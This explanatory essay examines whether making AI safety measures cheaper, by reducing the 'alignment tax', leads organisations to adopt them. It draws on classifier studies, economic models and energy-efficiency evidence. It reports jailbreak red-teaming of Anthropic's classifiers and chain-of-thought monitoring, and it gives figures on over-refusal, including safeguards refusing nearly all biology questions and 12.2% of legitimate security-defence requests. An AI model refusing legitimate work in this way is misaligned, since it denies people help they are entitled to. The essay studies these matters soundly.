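# Making safety measures cheaper so that organisations adopt them

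## The argument that cheaper safety measures get adopted

Some researchers try to get more organisations to use safety measures by making the measures cheaper, faster or easier to run. A safety measure is a device, technique or procedure meant to make accidents or misuse less likely or less harmful, such as a seat belt or a filter that stops an AI model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The researchers work on measures that organisations could use but mostly do not. In AI safety, this work is usually called "reducing the alignment tax".

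Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described one such case. Its researchers trained classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, to monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a test of the prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single trick that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found it. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, according to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In its announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that a system that refused so many harmless questions and used so much computing power "might not be practical to deploy". A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more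 computing power. Sharma and colleagues considered that good enough for deployment, but a year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that those figures had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Their successor refused 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its extra computing at roughly 1%. The fall in refusals is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since Cunningham and colleagues list a refusal rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the older system.

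The reasoning behind work of this kind has four premises:

1. Cost keeps the measure out of use.
2. Research can lower that cost.
3. Lower cost brings adoption.
4. Adoption reduces harm.

The strategy works only if all four hold for the measure in question. Lowering the cost does not improve safety if cost was not what kept organisations from adopting the measure, or if the measure is ineffective in use.

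### Why a firm can decline a measure that is worth its price

"Cost" here covers everything an organisation gives up to use a safety measure, which may include money, computing power, staff time, some of its product's performance, and weeks or months of delay. The safety tax is the sum of these costs.

An organisation that pays the tax for a safety measure receives only part of the measure's benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs a company $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of expected harm. Of that harm, $4 million would have fallen on the company itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, so the measure's private benefit is $4 million. The other $26 million is what economists call an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who decide whether to prevent it. Society as a whole would gain $20 million if the company used the measure,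 but the company would lose $6 million, so it would rationally decline if it looked only at its own accounts. If research cut the cost to $3 million, the company would gain $1 million by using the measure and would have a financial reason to adopt it, without any appeal to its conscience.

The AI researcher David Krueger applied this reasoning to human extinction in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023). He said that safety is a common good, so developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in reducing the risk of extinction. Any one company's accounts would reflect only a tiny share of such a loss.

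Safety techniques also vary widely in how much they benefit the companies that use them. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that much alignment work, which aims to make an AI system act as its developer intended, also makes the system more useful, so companies already have strong reasons to do it. The report therefore advises governments and foundations to favour work that reduces risk a great deal relative to how much it improves the product, because companies are more likely to neglect it. By the same logic, research to cut costs is most useful for measures that bring some benefit to the organisation using them, but less than they now cost.

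The strategy aims at adoption, which means putting a measure into regular use. An organisation may own a measure, announce it, or use it in name only without having adopted it. The difference between availability and adoption is easy to miss, even in careful reports. For instance, the 0.05% refusal rate comes from what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment on a month of live traffic. Engineers normally use that term for a trial in which a system records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Such a figure is good evidence that a measure is ready, but separate evidence is needed to show that a company relies on it day after day.

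### How each premise could be false

Premise 1, that cost keeps the measure out of use, is false when something else is the obstacle. Managers may doubt that the measure works, may never have heard of it, or may face no consequences for the harm it prevents. A price cut changes little in any of these cases.

The premise is also false when a safety measure brings the organisation a net benefit. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this is true of AI in general, because alignment has made virtually all leading models more capable, and GPT-4 is both better aligned and far more useful than its base model. The argument is strong for training that teaches a model to follow instructions, because customers pay for that ability. It is much weaker for a filter that blocks questions about weapons, because an ordinary customer notices the filter only when it blocks a legitimate request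 by mistake.

Premise 2 fails if the cost is inherent to the measure. Human review is the clearest candidate. Krueger used it as his example of expensive safety, saying that keeping a person in the loop will become very hard and very costly. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher from whom much of this argument comes, explains why in an undated Arbital essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. As AI gets cheaper relative to human labour, the penalty for involving a human grows, even if reviewers' wages stay the same. Research could still help by reducing how often the system needs a person, but that means replacing part of the measure, and someone then has to show that the replacement protects equally well.

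Premise 3, that lower cost brings adoption, can fail because the cost doesn't fall far enough. In the invented example, a cut from $10 million to $5 million would be a good research result but wouldn't change the company's decision. It is also easy to credit lower cost for adoption that had another cause. A government may require a measure, which makes it common and creates a market in which manufacturers learn to make it cheaply. The measure would then become cheap and common in the same decade, but because adoption lowered the cost.

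Premise 4 is false when the measure does not work. It can also be false when the measure does work, because of externalities, a problem that Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a system, and that an accident would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the developer's expected loss from an accident is $150 million, which is more than it would earn, so it does not release the system and nobody is harmed. A cheap safety measure then cuts the chance to 10%. The developer's expected loss falls to $50 million, so it releases the system, and the expected harm to everyone else rises from zero to $500 million.

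Guest and colleagues also describe how a false sense of security could produce the same result. Visible progress on safety may persuade regulators or developers that the risk is low, so they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. Guest and colleagues do not oppose alignment work because of either effect. They think that outside audits, licensing and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release could limit both. But these are governance measures, and making a safety measure cheaper does not put them in place.

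### Paying the tax and reducing it

The idea that making AI safe takes extra resources is older than the phrase "alignment tax". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and early AI safety researcher, discussed the extra time it might take on a page that a bibliography on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, dates to February 2017. In the copy on the Alignment Forum, he compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. He proposed for debate that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

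Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a speech that Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano's contribution was to distinguish two ways of dealing with the tax. The first is to pay it, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and do not deploy a system until it is aligned. The second is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that developers can align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until developers will bear the remaining cost. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared, describes the range of possible taxes. With no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With a maximum tax, alignment destroys everything useful about the system, and the choice is between unaligned AI and none. Real cases presumably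 lie in between, so the size of the tax is worth arguing about.

Christiano's essay gives a rough estimate of how small the extra cost of safety needs to be. He compares the cost of a safe system with that of the most efficient system that can do the same task, and judges that society has a good chance of coping with a 10% gap but is unlikely to cope with a tenfold one. This is because resources invested in the more productive, unsafe systems grow faster. He reckons that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply their share of influence by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade, so even a small fraction of unsafe investment would soon dominate. He therefore thinks that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and that the last few points matter little. These numbers are one person's judgements about a future economy run by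 AI systems that may pursue goals of their own, and they do not show how cheap a filter must be for a company to use it today.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to measure the tax, a term it used more narrowly for the performance a model loses through alignment. The researchers aligned models simply by giving them a text of some 4,600 words before each task. The text contained fourteen fictional conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They then ran standard tests with and without this text on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, often used to measure its size). On two programming tests, the smaller models did markedly worse with the text, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest did noticeably better.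 On Lambada, a test of predicting missing words, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the text. Askell and colleagues therefore headed their discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

The result was encouraging, but a prompt is a very light intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still reduce performance. The term "alignment tax" has also come to have several meanings. Yudkowsky was thinking of delay and Askell and colleagues of lost performance, while the LessWrong entry also counts developer time and computing power. Someone who claims that the alignment tax is small may be right about one of these without addressing the others.

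### Persuasion and compulsion

The EA Forum entry on the subject divides "paying the tax", a category in Christiano's scheme, into persuading individual organisations to pay and helping groups of them coordinate so that they can all pay together. Coordination matters when a company would accept the cost if its rivals did, but fears that they will undercut it. A mandate goes further than persuasion or voluntary agreement by legally requiring organisations to use a measure or reach a safety standard. Guest and colleagues, for example, suggest licensing regimes under which a regulator could block a release that poses more risk than society is willing to accept.

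For the company with the $10 million measure, persuasion works if its managers come to give weight to the $26 million of harm to strangers. A mandate works if the company expects to lose more than $6 million in penalties for refusing. Research on cost works if it brings the price of the measure below $4 million, and it requires no change in the managers' values or the law.

In practice people pursue the three together. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* places standards and monitoring beside alignment research, and values the research partly because it makes caution easier for every developer. Christiano likewise holds that strength on the technical side can make up for weakness on the social side, and vice versa. He would be surprised if international politics blocked unsafe AI that was many times more efficient than safe AI. If it were only modestly more efficient,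 rules that made unsafe projects slightly harder in the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough. Research that lowers the price of a safety measure can therefore be useful even if companies still wouldn't adopt the measure unprompted. A cut from $10 million to $6 million would not persuade the company in the example, but it would reduce the legal penalty needed to persuade it from $6 million to $2 million.

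## What a safety measure costs and how the cost is measured

The costs that make up the safety tax are measured in different units, such as test scores, dollars and months. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the costs of aligning a model into lost performance, development effort and delay to release. Measures that operate alongside a finished model, such as filters and monitors, also add running overhead, cause false refusals and change how staff work.

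### Lost performance, development effort and delay

Lost performance is the drop in what a model can do after safety training. Researchers usually measure it by running the same test before and after training and subtracting one score from the other. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning this way, and counts no tax if the score stays level or rises.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took this measurement in *Safety Tax* on s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason at length before answering. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, then tested it on mathematics and graduate-level science. When the safe responses were short, flat refusals, the share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is lower than the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. When the safe responses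 contained long reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the share of harmful answers was still 30.8%.

Development effort covers the money, computing power and staff time that go into building a measure. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. His "pretty rough" guess is that it cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the training run for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Experimental runs account for some of the difference between the two figures, but much of it is presumably the work of the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers and the researchers who built the software.

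The computing power needed to apply a safety measure is also a poor guide to how much the measure will reduce performance. Huang and colleagues roughly halved the accuracy of s1.1-32B with flat-refusal training that took ten minutes on eight processors.

Delay is the time between having a capable model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. For InstructGPT and similar models, developers had to collect prompts and example answers, train on them, collect human rankings of further answers, train on those too, and evaluate the result. Leike says this took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three because it could reuse much of the data and code. He didn't expect the process to stay this fast, because developers would need new techniques once models did work that people struggle to judge, and the tools for those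 techniques were still under development.

### Running overhead, false refusals and friction

Running overhead is the extra cost of operating a system with a safety measure, as a percentage of the cost of operating it without one. Sharma and colleagues, for example, reported that Anthropic's revised classifiers required 23.7% more computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a related trade-off, the "monitorability tax". A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its written reasoning is easier to check for misbehaviour. The tax is the extra computing power or slight loss of capability that comes with using the smaller model.

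A false refusal occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. Anthropic accepted many false refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it also acknowledged that a new computer security classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

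Leike treats false refusals as a form of lost performance. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards made some legitimate uses harder. Two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used, although he notes that they differed in other ways too. False refusals are still worth counting separately, because a filter can block a request that the model could have handled well, and a test of the model alone would not show that loss.

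Friction is the effort of working in a new way. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* (2026), an essay on the EA Forum, describes a company that lets only a few trusted employees use its bank account directly, while everyone else has to file a request. The essay proposes the same arrangement for AI actions with serious consequences. If an engineer has to wait a day for approval, the delay matters, but it would not show up in a percentage of computing power. Friction also affects the people who install a measure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) advises researchers to fit safety techniques into the way developers already train models. Its proposed technique adds synthetic text to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm or model design.

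Some of these costs arise once and others recur. Suppose a filter costs $5 million to build and a hundredth of a cent per query to run. A company with 10 billion queries a year would spend $1 million a year running it, which would add up to the building cost after five years. A company with 100 million queries a year would spend only $10,000 a year on running it, but would still need $5 million to build it. Giving the small company a finished filter would remove nearly all of its cost, while the large company would also benefit a lot from a filter that was cheaper to run. False refusals recur for both companies, and each new model can bring another delay.

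### Converting lost performance into computing power

A seven-point fall in test accuracy is hard to compare with a bill for electricity and processors. Leike therefore suggests measuring the tax as the percentage of extra computing power the aligned model would need, when answering, to do as well as the unaligned one. The model could use the extra power to write several answers and keep the best. If it must write two answers to every task instead of one, its computing power doubles and the tax is 100%.

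Leike's second example is a model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks. He multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%. But out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and ten need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100, or 30% extra computing. The 40% figure includes the one answer that the model would have written anyway, which Leike left out when he put the tax for two answers at 100%. In general, if a fraction p of tasks need k answers each and the rest need one, the tax is p × (k − 1).

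By the same arithmetic, a very expensive measure can have a low overall cost if it applies to few actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* considers a measure that makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1% of actions. This adds about 10% to the system's total cost (99 × 0.1%). The essay uses this example to answer the common objection that a developer who pays for costly safety will lose out to one who does not. That objection usually assumes that every action bears the cost. The proposal depends on finding the dangerous 0.1% cheaply and reliably, since an action that the developer wrongly classes as harmless gets no extra protection.

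Leike's conversion also has limits. Writing four answers helps only if something can pick out the best one, which is easier for a computer program that can be tested than for legal advice. Extra attempts also don't help if safety training has left the model completely unable to solve a problem.

### Measures that pay for themselves

The cost of a safety measure can also be negative, as with InstructGPT, the best-known early case. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then had people rank further answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as a reward for training the first. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

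InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing in some of the kind of training GPT-3 originally had. They thought the remaining loss mattered because "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

The safety gains were partial. When a task supplied the relevant facts, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, and it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. But it also usually followed harmful instructions, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible. Ouyang and colleagues had made a model that did what users asked, and left the harder job of making it refuse some of them for later work. Leike similarly cautions that the preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for content restrictions, which may have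 a cost of their own.

Some writers on AI safety have since called measures of this kind "alignment windfalls". A windfall is an investment that a company expects will both help align very powerful AI and improve the company's own finances within about a year. Tools that show how a model reaches its answers might qualify, if customers would buy them to find faults in their own systems. Researchers can do more to get windfalls adopted by finding them and showing that they work than by reducing their price.

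### Costs that change as AI improves

A measure that is cheap for today's models may be expensive for later ones. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) therefore represents the safety tax as a curve. The horizontal axis is the capability of a dangerous technology. The vertical axis is the total investment in safety needed by that point to keep the technology safe, as a percentage of the total investment in capability. If developers had spent $1 billion on capability and needed to have spent $100 million on safety, the tax would be 10%.

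The curve can take several shapes. Some problems are "once-and-done", and the required tax falls as the technology advances. For example, after engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use the same solution for much larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each improvement in computing creates new openings for attackers, so defenders have to keep spending. Many problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but every message that uses them still has a small overhead.

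Cotton-Barratt expects that the cost of safety will typically rise to a peak as a technology develops, then settle at a lower, permanent level. A weak technology needs little safety work, and once a technology is mature, developers only have to pay to apply known solutions. In between, they must also pay for the research that finds those solutions. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether society can cope, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how high the permanent level is. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage, while a peak at which safety needs 1,000 times the investment in capability would require very serious coordination. On this view, an overhead of 1% on a current model may be of little use for predicting what the same kind of protection will cost at the peak.

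Jeremy Canale, an independent researcher, tried to measure part of such a curve in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which examines how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target grows with model size, N. If the effort grows in proportion to N raised to a power below 1, it takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. Canale reanalysed public data on small language models that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computing power needed to bring the attackers' success rate below 10% grew as N to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much.

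The results differed between risks. In a separate pilot on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing power needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain for Canale to say whether scale helped. These results cover particular training methods and open models, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced systems.

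### A geometric model of the trade-off

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why safety training sometimes reduces a model's performance and sometimes does not. As a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model better at some task. Alignment training can move the point only up to a distance B, because developers penalise training that takes a model too far from its original behaviour.

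Let α be the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction, and ΔC the change in capability. The largest gain in safety that training can achieve, ΔS, is then:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − (ΔC)²)

If the two directions are at right angles, cos α is 0 and sin α is 1. Developers can then use the whole distance for safety without changing capability, so ΔS equals B.

At the other extreme α is zero, the two directions coincide, and the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC. Every gain in safety then brings an equal gain in capability, although Young describes this case as a linear and unavoidable trade-off. Developers could not make the model safer while holding its capability fixed, but they would seldom want to. When α is 180 degrees, the directions are opposed and ΔS = −ΔC, so every gain in safety reduces capability by the same amount.

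Young's "tax rate" does not distinguish between these cases because, for a single capability, it equals cos² α, and squaring removes the sign. With B set to 1, the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, and in both cases developers can gain 0.87 units of safety without changing capability. Gaining the remaining 0.13 units raises capability by half a unit at 60 degrees and lowers it by half a unit at 120. A developer would therefore need to know the sign of cos α as well as the rate.

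Young's model assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a neural network stores concepts as directions in its internal space. Other researchers have found some support for this, including evidence that a single direction largely controls whether a network refuses a request. Young's result holds only for small changes and average behaviour, and Young expects resistance to deliberate attacks to cost more. The paper reports no new experiments, and Young does not present the theory's agreement with earlier findings as evidence for it.

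The most useful idea in Young's paper for reducing the tax is that safety can overlap with other skills for two reasons. One is that a small model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, and this overlap should shrink as models grow. The other is that the tasks themselves are related. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling what a reader believes, so making a model of any size worse at one may make it worse at the other. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of increasing size. If the tax levels off above zero, the remainder is probably inherent in the task, and research could not reduce it.

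### Why one percentage can mislead

The average cost of a safety measure can be low even when a few users bear almost all of it. When the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 on its general index, the safeguards passed roughly 8% of tasks to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A biology laboratory might therefore find the product useless, even though a company that writes marketing copy might never notice the safeguards.

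The pattern also appears within a single profession. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges between language models and students who were defending live computer systems in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, and the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and none of the requests for help reading logs. Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused.

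A safeguard's measured false-alarm rate also depends on the text used to test it. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts false alarms separately on several kinds of harmless text, including random long documents and requests that merely look dangerous. A safeguard can do well on the random documents and badly on the requests. Small samples add further uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues reported a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals from a sample of 5,000 conversations, which amounts to about 19 conversations.

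A percentage also means little unless it is reported with the gain in safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, points out that studies of the alignment tax measure different things under different conditions, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. Huang and colleagues' results show why. They gave three reasoning models the same safety training, using examples with long reasoning, and tested them on the same science questions. s1.1-32B lost seven points of accuracy, and its rate of harmful answers halved. A model from DeepSeek lost only one point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

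## When a lower cost changes an organisation's decision

A firm that looks only at its own accounts will adopt a safety measure if it gains at least as much from the measure as it pays for it. In symbols, the firm adopts if

b + s × Δp × L + m ≥ c

The cost, c, is the whole safety tax expressed in money, and b is the commercial benefit, such as sales to customers who want a safer product. L is the total loss to everyone from an accident, and Δp is the amount by which the measure lowers the probability of an accident, so Δp × L is the expected harm that the measure prevents. The firm bears only a share, s, of that harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost business. The penalty that the firm can expect for not adopting the measure is m. If a regulator would fine the firm $20 million but has only a one-in-four chance of catching it, m is $5 million.

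The sum on the left-hand side is the firm's adoption threshold, the highest cost at which it will adopt the measure. Suppose a measure lowers the annual chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cause $10 billion of damage, so the measure prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. The firm would bear 10% of the damage, so its share of the saving is $10 million. With a commercial benefit of $5 million and no penalty, its threshold is $15 million. It declines the measure at $40 million a year but adopts it if research cuts the cost to $12 million.

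If the firm would bear only 1% of the damage, its share of the saving is $1 million and its threshold is $6 million. The same cut in cost, from $40 million to $12 million, would not change the firm's decision, because $12 million is still above the threshold. The measure is still worth up to $105 million a year to society.

A firm may bear only a small share of the loss because victims cannot sue or cannot trace the harm, or because the law puts the loss on someone else, as it largely does with injuries from table saws. The share is also small when the loss is much larger than the firm's worth. A firm worth $500 million can lose at most $500 million, so it bears no more than 5% of a $10 billion loss and 0.5% of a $100 billion one. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the firm, the firm has no further financial reason to prevent a worse one.

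Managers also have to act on their own estimates. If the managers in the first example believe that the measure lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points instead of one, their threshold is again $6 million. If the measure costs $12 million, researchers would do better to prove that it works, which would raise the threshold to $15 million, than to cut the price by another few million.

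### Firms with different thresholds

Firms differ in size, customers and legal exposure, so they have different thresholds. Suppose five firms could use the invented measure, with thresholds of $4 million, $8 million, $15 million, $30 million and $60 million. Only the last firm adopts it at a cost of $40 million, but three firms do at $12 million.

The number of firms a cost cut adds depends on how many thresholds lie between the old cost and the new one. Cutting the cost from $40 million to $31 million would save the one adopter $9 million a year but add no others, while cutting it from $16 million to $15 million would add a firm. Since researchers seldom know the thresholds, they may steadily lower the cost for years without any visible effect on adoption, and then see several firms adopt at once. The remaining firms are also the hardest to persuade. Researchers would have to lower the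 cost from $12 million to $8 million to add the fourth firm, and to $4 million to add the fifth.

A penalty raises every firm's threshold by the same amount, so getting all five firms to adopt the measure would take an expected penalty of $36 million at the old cost and $8 million at the new one.

Research on reducing cost therefore increases adoption most when the price is not far above what many firms would pay. When s is close to zero and there is no penalty, the threshold is little more than b, so firms will adopt the measure only if it becomes almost free or starts to earn money. When the price is far above every firm's threshold, only a very large price cut will lead firms to adopt the measure.

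Hassett and Metcalf (1992), in *Energy Tax Credits and Residential Conservation Investment*, applied the same reasoning to home insulation. Houses differ in how much energy insulation would save, so as energy becomes more expensive relative to insulation, the households with the most to gain invest first and the others wait.

### Evidence from energy-saving technology

Energy-saving technology is useful for testing how people respond to cost, because both the cost and the benefit are in money and there are records of many thousands of decisions. The usual measure is the payback period, the up-front cost divided by the yearly saving. A project that costs $10,000 and saves $5,000 a year has a payback period of two years. Either halving the cost or doubling the saving shortens it to one year. A buyer who cares only about payback should therefore respond equally whether the cost falls or the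 saving rises by the same factor.

Economists have found that buyers respond more to up-front costs than to energy prices. Jaffe and Stavins (1995) compared how energy prices, insulation costs and building codes affected insulation in new American homes across states from 1979 to 1988. According to a summary by Working Group III of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate change panel, they found that a subsidy on insulation costs would have been about three times as effective as an energy tax of the same percentage. Hassett and Metcalf (1995) put the ratio for home improvements at about eight.

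Hassett and Metcalf followed the tax returns of 37,658 Americans from 1979 to 1981. The federal government gave a 15% tax credit for insulation, storm windows and similar improvements, and nine states added their own incentives at some point before 1985. The researchers compared each household with itself over time to separate the effect of these incentives from people's lasting tastes and the condition of their homes. They estimated that lowering the after-tax price by ten percentage points would raise the share of households investing from 5.7% to 7.1%. The published version, *Energy Tax Credits and Residential Conservation Investment* (Metcalf and Hassett, 1995), describes this in its abstract as a 24% increase in the probability of investing. The proportional effect is large, but it amounts to only 14 more households in every thousand. In the 1992 version, the effect of energy prices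 was not distinguishable from zero, so the ratio of eight is probably imprecise.

The evidence closest to a firm's decision comes from *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004). Since 1976 the US Department of Energy has paid university teams to inspect small and medium-sized factories and recommend ways to save energy. The teams telephone some months later to ask which recommendations the factory adopted. Anderson and Newell analysed 38,920 recommendations to 9,034 factories between 1981 and 2000. The average recommended project cost $7,400 and would save about $5,600 a year, yet the factories adopted only 53% of the recommendations.

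To estimate the effect of cost, Anderson and Newell compared the projects that a plant accepted with those that the same plant rejected. A 10% higher cost lowered the probability of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% higher yearly saving raised it by about 0.6. The effect of cost was about 40% greater, a much smaller gap than in the two earlier studies. The gap was smaller partly because the earlier studies used only changes in energy prices, which buyers may expect to be temporary, while Anderson and Newell used factory inspectors' estimates of each project's savings. When they looked at energy prices alone, the effect of cost was a little more than twice the effect of prices.

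All three studies therefore support cutting the up-front cost over raising the later reward by the same percentage. They give less support to the idea that a price cut alone brings wide adoption. By Anderson and Newell's estimates, halving the cost of an average project would raise its chance of adoption by only about six percentage points. The effect may also be uneven. Most of these firms regarded $5,000 as a large investment, and projects of $10,000 or more often needed approval as capital spending instead of coming out of the maintenance budget. A price cut that lets a plant manager approve a project alone may matter more than a larger cut that does not.

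### Why buyers turn down projects that would pay

Half of the plants in Anderson and Newell's sample that adopted some projects and rejected others had a payback threshold of 1.2 years or less. For equipment that lasts ten years, that threshold amounts to requiring a return of about 80% a year. Small manufacturers report in surveys that they use similar cut-offs for other investments, so short thresholds aren't specific to energy projects.

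Managers may also have good reason to discount engineers' estimates of savings. Anderson and Newell cite earlier evaluations in which energy programmes run by utilities typically achieved only 50–80% of the predicted savings. A manager who expects a similar shortfall will reject some projects that would be profitable if the estimates were right.

Hassett and Metcalf offer a different explanation. A household cannot resell insulation once it is installed, so if energy prices might fall, it can do better by waiting, even when the investment looks profitable today. Using their estimates of how energy prices vary, they found that investing made sense only once the expected savings were worth 4.23 times the cost. In their simulations, 40% of households invested within five years when there was no uncertainty, but an average of only 7.5% had invested after ten years when there was. A 15% tax credit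 immediately raised investment from about 27% to 43% of households in the simulation without uncertainty, but had almost no effect when uncertainty was included.

The adoption condition leaves this out because it assumes a firm must adopt now or never. If the invented firm with the $15 million threshold applied the same multiple, it would not adopt until the cost fell to about $3.5 million. The multiple for a software safeguard is probably much smaller, since a company can switch off a filter that proves to be a mistake, although it cannot recover the money spent building the filter. But research can itself give companies a reason to wait, because a company that expects next year's version of a safeguard to cost half as much may put off buying this year's.

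### How far safety resembles energy saving

Energy-saving measures differ from safety measures mainly in who benefits. A factory that installs a better motor keeps the whole saving on its electricity bill, while much of the benefit of a safety measure goes to people outside the firm. Plants still rejected nearly half of the energy projects, which would have paid for themselves in little more than a year on average. Firms are unlikely to be keener on measures that pay them less, so in this respect the energy studies probably overstate how readily firms would adopt safety measures at a given price.

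New homes are a partial exception. The builder pays for the insulation and the occupant pays the heating bills, so the builder gains only if buyers will pay more for a well-insulated house. The builder is thus closer to the position of a firm whose customers or neighbours bear the cost of accidents. This may be one reason builders responded so much more to the cost of insulation than to the price of energy.

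The benefits of safety are also harder to see than energy savings, which a plant can read off a meter, because a company never learns which accidents it avoided. If buyers already give too little weight to uncertain energy savings, they may give even less to a small reduction in the chance of a disaster. Lowering c would then be more effective than raising expected liability by the same percentage. But results from insulation and factory motors can't settle whether this is true of AI developers, which are few, large and under close public attention.

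The IPCC points out that a subsidy can require a lot of public money for each additional adopter, because it also goes to people who would have bought the technology anyway. Research that makes the technology cheaper lowers the price for those people too, but its sponsor pays for the discovery only once. Hassett and Metcalf write that a tax credit may encourage less adoption than a direct price cut of the same size, because people have to know about the credit, fill in the forms and owe enough tax to use it.

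Legal requirements work through m, but they do not always change what firms do. In a study of building codes and energy use, Jacobsen and Kotchen report that Jaffe and Stavins found no significant effect of state codes on how much insulation builders installed. They note that a code changes nothing if nobody enforces it or if it requires no more than builders already do. For a firm that already meets the standard or expects no inspection, m is therefore zero.

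### Testing whether cost is the obstacle

Cost is the deciding obstacle if an organisation would adopt a measure if it were free. Anderson and Newell's data provide an approximate test. As the payback period approached zero, adoption rose only to about 70%. In the other 30% of cases, either something else prevented adoption or the inspectors had missed a cost. For example, changes to a plant's operations, such as better scheduling and maintenance, cost only $2,600 on average and had some of the shortest payback periods, but plants adopted just half of them. Anderson and Newell suspect that some required a temporary shutdown, which the estimates left out.

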